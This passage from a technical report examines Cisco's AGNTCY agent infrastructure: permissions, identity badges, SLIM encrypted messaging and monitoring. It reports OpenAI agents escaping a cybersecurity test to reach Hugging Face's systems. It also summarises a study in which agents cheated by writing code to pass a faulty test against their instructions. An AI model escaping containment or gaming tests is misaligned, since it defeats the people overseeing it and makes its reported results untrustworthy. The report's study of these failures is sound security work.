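Outshift replies that narrow permissions limit the damage. They do, but how much depends on the harm a permitted tool can do. A deceived agent that can only book leave may book the wrong day, but it can't approve a timesheet. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) considers a hypothetical user who allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. If the system reduces this to a general permission to send mail, the mail service will correctly accept the credential for a message to Bob.

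The rules in AGNTCY's documentation have the same weakness, since they have no field for recipients or amounts. The Coalition's stricter sample rule allows payments only if they are at most 5,000, go to approved suppliers and have a risk score below 70.

Permissions can also add up. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Revoking a permission doesn't cancel an order that an agent has already submitted.

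AGNTCY's post begins with an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AGNTCY blames the incident on tying authority to the agent instead of the task. But the agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, and a permission check can't stop an agent that bypasses it. Narrower credentials might have limited what the agents could do after they escaped.

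### How AGNTCY compares with other guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, approved its guidance in March 2026. The guidance shares much of AGNTCY's general approach but recommends more than AGNTCY delivers today.

| Coalition's recommendation | AGNTCY as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build on existing identity providers | Available |
| Replace standing permissions with short-lived ones for each task | Standing rules for tools; task-bound permissions still in design |
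| Check permissions at every step between agents and tools | Checks on tool calls; no named operation to check in A2A messages |
| For higher-risk agents, prove that the running code matches a signed manifest | Badges cover the description, not the running code |
| Cancel all further delegations when someone revokes the first | Badges are revocable; rules for task permissions don't exist yet |

The fourth row matters because an attacker could replace the approved AI model while the agent keeps its credentials. The contributors include employees of Cisco, Dell, Google and Red Hat, four of the five companies on AGNTCY's steering committee, so the agreement on general principles is not independent support for AGNTCY.

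Cisco has since published its own security architecture. In *Building a Security Framework for the Agentic Enterprise*, Cam-Winget (2026) recommends logging each action and using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, tied to the agent and to whoever delegated the task. She also covers agents that a company doesn't manage, which security staff can detect and restrict even if the agents have no verifiable identity, whereas AGNTCY's badges help only with agents that somebody has registered. Her November post doesn't mention AGNTCY.

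Cam-Winget cites a Cisco survey of 1,380 IT and security leaders, 24% of whom reported an incident in the past year involving an AI agent or other non-human account with compromised, excessive or unauthorized access. The figure doesn't separate agents from ordinary automated accounts, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are with agents.

### The Webex deployment

Webex, Cisco's business for online meetings and contact centres, has built AGNTCY's directory and identity system into its platform. The integration began with a demonstration in 2025. According to Outshift by Cisco, a Webex agent worked with agents from two healthcare companies, Infermedica and Infinitus, to assess symptoms, check insurance and schedule appointments.

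Jain (2026), in *Webex Leverages AGNTCY Directory and Identity for Agentic Apps*, announced Webex's integration with AGNTCY in February 2026. When a developer registers an MCP server, Webex issues a badge, which it checks later when the server is in use. Support for registering A2A agents was still to come. Besides a server's origin, the badge shows which of four classes it belongs to: Cisco's own certified servers, other developers' servers that Cisco has certified, servers Cisco has only reviewed, and servers imported from outside registries. Jain doesn't explain what certification or review involves. Customers' administrators turn individual tools on or off in Control Hub, Webex's own management software.

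Neither Jain nor Outshift by Cisco, in its project summary, gives measured results, such as the number of servers registered or badges rejected. Webex advertises outside servers including Salesforce, Jira and Slack, but notes on a help page that it is still onboarding some of them.

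## How agents exchange messages and are monitored

After the biotech firm's agent has found the laboratory's agent and checked its badge, the two must exchange designs and results through both companies' firewalls. They do this using SLIM, AGNTCY's messaging protocol. Each agent registers with a network of servers, called routing nodes, that pass messages on. Only the routing nodes need to be publicly reachable, so neither company has to open its own network to incoming connections.

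*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) is an Internet-Draft dated 2 November 2026 that sets out the current design. All four authors work at Cisco. It is an individual draft with no standards status, and it expires in May 2027. Its intended status is informational, so it would not become an internet standard even if the Internet Engineering Task Force published it.

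### Names, nodes and sessions

Every agent on SLIM has a four-part name in the form organization/namespace/service/id. The laboratory might choose northlab/chemistry/synthesis for the agent that controls its robots. The software then adds an id for each running copy, derived from that copy's authenticated identity. A message sent to the three-part name can go to any available copy, while a message sent to the full name goes to one particular copy, such as the one in the middle of an experiment.

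A routing node keeps a table of its connections and a table of which agents or nodes subscribe to which names. When a message arrives, the node compares its destination with the subscriptions and forwards it to those that match. Operators can configure the nodes directly or manage them from a separate control system that messages never pass through.

The session layer, software that runs with each agent, opens sessions between two agents or within a group. It can also encrypt messages and resend lost ones. Group members send regular signals to show they are still online. An agent that temporarily loses its connection remains a member of the group and can rejoin.

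### One message in a group of four

Suppose the firm's modelling agent needs to work with the laboratory's robot agent, a safety reviewer and a supplier's purchasing agent. With encryption on, a message would travel like this:

1. The modelling agent creates a group channel and invites the other three. This makes it the moderator, the member with the authority to admit and remove others.
2. The four session layers set up shared keys through MLS (Messaging Layer Security), a 2023 internet standard for end-to-end encryption in groups whose members change.
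3. The modelling agent writes a request to make a compound. Its session layer encrypts the text once and adds a header with the channel's name, which stays readable.
4. The nearest routing node looks up the name and forwards the message towards the other three agents, perhaps through more nodes.
5. Each recipient's session layer decrypts the text and, if the developers have chosen this setting, confirms that it arrived.

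When the supplier's part is over, the moderator removes the purchasing agent, and the group then needs keys that this agent doesn't have. MLS makes this change efficiently by arranging the members in a tree. The moderator (A) and the robot agent (B) share one branch, the reviewer (C) and the purchasing agent (D) share another, and the branches meet at the top. Each agent has only the secret keys on its own path to the top, so D has the key for the branch CD and the key at the top.

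To remove D, A takes these steps:

1. It deletes D's entry, the key for CD and the key at the top.
2. It creates new keys for itself, for the branch AB and for the top.
3. It encrypts the new AB secret for B, who can compute the new top secret from it.
4. It encrypts the new top secret for C with C's own public key, since the CD branch no longer has one.

The three remaining agents then compute a new group secret. In simplified form:

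Kₙ₊₁ = KDF(Iₙ, S, Gₙ₊₁)

KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. Iₙ is a secret carried over from before the removal, S is the new secret from the top of the tree, and Gₙ₊₁ describes the new group. D knows Iₙ, but nobody has sent it S, so it can't compute the new group secret Kₙ₊₁.

To remove one member from a full group of 1,024 agents, the moderator would have to encrypt at most 18 secrets, compared with 1,022 if it encrypted a new key separately for each of the other remaining agents.

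D keeps whatever it received before it left. MLS also can't alert the moderator to a misbehaving agent, so a person or another program has to notice the problem.

*An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, July 2026) describes a quicker way to eject a compromised agent, by revoking its OAuth token and leaving the tree unchanged. This can shut the agent out of the network, but it doesn't change the group's keys, so the agent could still read messages if a dishonest routing node kept passing them on. To be safe, a group should both revoke the token and remove the agent from the tree.

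The July overview also says that future messages stay secure after an attacker steals an agent's credentials. MLS can provide this only after the agent has replaced its keys and the attacker has lost access to the machine.

### Running A2A and MCP over SLIM

In both A2A and MCP, one program sends a request and another answers it. Ordinary messaging systems don't tie an answer to a particular request, so AGNTCY adds a layer called SLIMRPC. When the firm's agent sends an A2A request, SLIMRPC attaches the operation's name and a unique call number. Later messages in the same call carry that number, so two agents can run many calls at once over a single session.

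An agent can also send one request to several others. For example, the firm could ask five laboratories for their earliest free date. SLIMRPC would set up a group with the firm's agent as moderator and label each reply with its sender. If one laboratory returns an error, the other replies still arrive. The call ends only when all five have finished, so developers would probably want to set a time limit.

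A call gets whatever protection its session has, which means that moving A2A traffic to SLIM doesn't by itself encrypt it end to end.

### Protections that developers have to turn on

The July 2025 version of *Secure Interactive Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and Sardara, 2025) required every sender to belong to an MLS group. By November 2026, MLS had become one of several optional settings.

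| Optional setting | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| TLS, the encryption that websites use | Outsiders read traffic on one leg of the route |
| MLS | Routing nodes read the content |
| Identity binding | An agent uses a name that belongs to someone else |
| Header integrity | Someone alters a message's routing details between nodes |
| Replay protection | An attacker resends an old group command |
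| Acknowledgements and retries | A message gets lost and nobody notices |

The difference between TLS and MLS matters most when an outside company runs the nodes. TLS protects a message on the way to a node, but the node decrypts it before sending it on. With MLS, the node handles only ciphertext and routing details. Those details can still be sensitive. The node's operator would see from a name like northlab/chemistry/synthesis which laboratory the biotech firm is dealing with, and from the traffic how often.

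The id in a SLIM name comes from the agent's identity, but Muscariello and colleagues warn in the November draft that the id is only for routing. Unless the session layer checks the id against a verified identity, the laboratory's name on a message doesn't prove that the laboratory sent it.

Outshift describes its work as "quantum-safe infrastructure". A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most encryption depends on, and an attacker could record messages today to decrypt them later. SLIM operators could set up quantum-safe protection, but not every user gets it. Under the November draft, neighbouring routing nodes can negotiate keys that combine conventional and post-quantum methods. These keys cover the links between nodes, and their stated use in the draft is checking message headers.

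To protect the content from end to end, the agents would need MLS with a post-quantum cipher suite, a set of encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. Muscariello and colleagues acknowledge this in the July overview. The original MLS standard includes only conventional cipher suites.

### How SLIM compares with older messaging systems

In the July overview, SLIM's own designers compare it with AMQP, MQTT, NATS and Kafka, which companies already use to pass messages between programs. Their best argument is that the older systems rely mainly on TLS, so the servers in the middle can read the messages. A company could encrypt its messages before sending them through Kafka, but it would then have to manage the keys itself whenever an agent joined or left. SLIM's session layer can manage the keys automatically.

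The performance claims are less well supported. Muscariello and colleagues argue that SLIM should be efficient because it uses a compact binary format and carries many conversations over one connection. But their section on performance gives no timings or throughput figures, and they acknowledge that Kafka excels at raw throughput. Kafka also stores messages so companies can replay them later, which is useful for audits. On this evidence, a company that trusts its own servers and already runs Kafka would have little reason to switch to SLIM.

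### Recording what the agents did

Observability is the ability to reconstruct what a running system did from the records it emits. AGNTCY builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Each operation produces a "span" with a start time, an end time and other details, and the spans from one job form a "trace". An ordinary trace might show that a call took two seconds and returned no error. This isn't enough for agents, because they can return a wrong answer quickly and without an error.

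In 2025, Outshift and Microsoft introduced extensions to OpenTelemetry for recording the behaviour of multi-agent systems. AGNTCY also has a Metrics Compute Engine, built with Splunk, a monitoring company that Cisco owns. The engine uses language models to score agents' outputs. It can check thousands of answers, more than a person would have time to read, but the scores are only as reliable as the models' judgement.

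One test of this general approach comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley. They had a language model label the failures in agents' traces and compared its labels with those of human experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The result was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is good agreement, but the comparison used only ten traces and tested a different tool from AGNTCY's.

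End-to-end encryption limits where this kind of monitoring can happen. A routing node can count and time encrypted messages, but it can't read them to check whether an agent ordered the right chemical. The agents' own software has to record the content before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

The company then has a second copy of the conversation in its monitoring system. Anyone who can open that system can read what MLS hid from the routing nodes, unless the company removes sensitive text or encrypts the records too. Monitoring is also harder when the agents belong to different companies. The biotech firm can record what its own agent sent and received, but it needs the laboratory's cooperation to see what the robot agent did in between. An attacker who controls an agent's software can also falsify its records, though comparing them with the other members' copies would expose some of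 the changes.

### When every message arrives and the answer is wrong

Vijoy Pandey, who runs Outshift, said in Fierce Network's *Cisco is building an “Internet of Cognition”* that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY handle the syntax of communication, but that agents don't understand the meaning behind the messages. VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), which Outshift sponsored, includes his example of a customer who wants a feature that supports 100,000 users. The customer means 100,000 at the same time, but the engineering agents build for 100,000 in total, a misunderstanding that encrypting the messages wouldn't prevent.

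In November 2026, Pandey said that his team had found a "cognitive failure" in every multi-agent session it analysed. According to SuperDataScience's *Connection Is Not Cognition* (2026), the sessions came from Outshift's own production systems and from public traces. VentureBeat defines a cognitive failure as agents failing to align on a goal, coordinate their work, negotiate trade-offs or check the result, a definition broad enough to include many harmless lapses. VentureBeat also limits the finding to one category of failure, but the podcast's summary omits this limit.

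Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article by MIT Technology Review's custom content arm, describes an experiment Outshift ran with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Every session had at least one case in which agents misread each other, verified nothing and reached a false consensus.

| Such failures in a session | Sessions with an accurate result |
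|---|---|
| One | 98% |
| Two | 81% |
| Three | 16% |

These figures make the headline claim less alarming, since a session with one failure nearly always ended well. The drop at three failures is much more worrying, but the failures may not have caused it, because a hard task could produce both more misunderstandings and more wrong answers. Neither Newsroom America nor the podcast's written summary gives the number of sessions, so the 16% could be based on very few sessions.

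Outshift also staged debates among teams of five agents, and 75% ended with all five agreeing on the wrong outcome. Pandey takes this as a warning against judging agents by cost, because a team that gives in early uses fewer tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge). But the 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were, since the debates would have helped if a single agent would have got 90% of them wrong.

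*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents settled on an answer too early in 1,913 of 3,211 failed runs, or 59.6%. This supports Pandey's view that premature agreement is common when agent teams fail. It can't support the claim about every session, because the count covers only failed runs.

Outshift has released four open-source tools in response:

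- Scope reads OpenTelemetry traces and looks for points where agents drift from their shared goal.
- Accord is a protocol for agreeing on what a task means before work starts.
- Concord is a protocol for coordinating and negotiating during the work.
- MAS Lab tests whether the system delivers the outcome its owners specified.

Outshift publishes these tools separately from AGNTCY, in a GitHub organisation for what it calls the Internet of Cognition. *Scaling Out Superintelligence* (Pandey, 2026) presents the Internet of Cognition as a way to scale up intelligence across many agents. The tools depend on similar foundations to AGNTCY, as Accord and Concord work on top of A2A and MCP, and Scope uses the extensions that Outshift developed with Microsoft.

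Outshift's published example for Scope is a trip-planning application. Standard monitoring scored its operational health at 66%, while Scope found four cognitive failures and scored its completion at 0%. The example shows why operators should check outcomes as well as software health, but it fits less well with Pandey's remark to VentureBeat that every dashboard will "show green" while outcomes go wrong, since a score of 66% would already worry most operators.

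Accord faces a harder problem because agents can agree on the wrong answer, as they usually did in Outshift's own debates. A protocol for agreeing on a task could have caught the confusion over 100,000 users if one of the agents had asked the customer. If they had all made the same assumption, they would have agreed on it and carried on. Someone outside the group has to specify the right outcome, so MAS Lab may prove the most useful of the four.

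### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Agents can understand each other perfectly and still break the rules. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this by comparing agents that worked alone with agents in teams. The study did not test AGNTCY, but its agents shared their work the way agents in a SLIM group might.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, although the instructions forbade it. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

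Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16. Each team had a shared file with the code that every member had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. They couldn't have copied their teammates, because the file was still empty.

A third experiment traced the increase to a single line in the instructions. Only the teams had been told that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave the same line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The increase therefore came from the wording rather than from teamwork, and anyone who writes instructions for agents could make the same mistake.

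SLIM's security features wouldn't have prevented any of this. The cheating agents were genuine members of their teams, so MLS would have delivered their code to the others safely. Monitoring might help if it checks the right thing, but a system that scores agents by the tests they pass would give the cheaters higher scores than the honest agents. A moderator could remove a cheater once someone noticed, but a replacement with the same instructions might cheat too.

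### Evidence from deployments

Most of the evidence that these systems work in practice comes from Cisco. Outshift told VentureBeat that it runs multi-agent systems in production for healthcare, video surveillance and platform engineering (maintaining a company's internal software tools). Pandey also described CAIPE, an internal Cisco system of 20 cooperating agents, in Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Intelligence Out*. None of this shows how much traffic goes over SLIM or how many sessions use MLS.

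The IT services company SoftServe joined AGNTCY and Cisco's Outshift for a webinar scheduled for 23 October 2025. They advertised it as a demonstration of how SLIM enables real-time collaboration and scalable deployments. The webinar is evidence of a partnership, but a customer deciding whether to use SLIM would need to know how many agents SoftServe connected, how many messages those agents exchanged and how often delivery failed.
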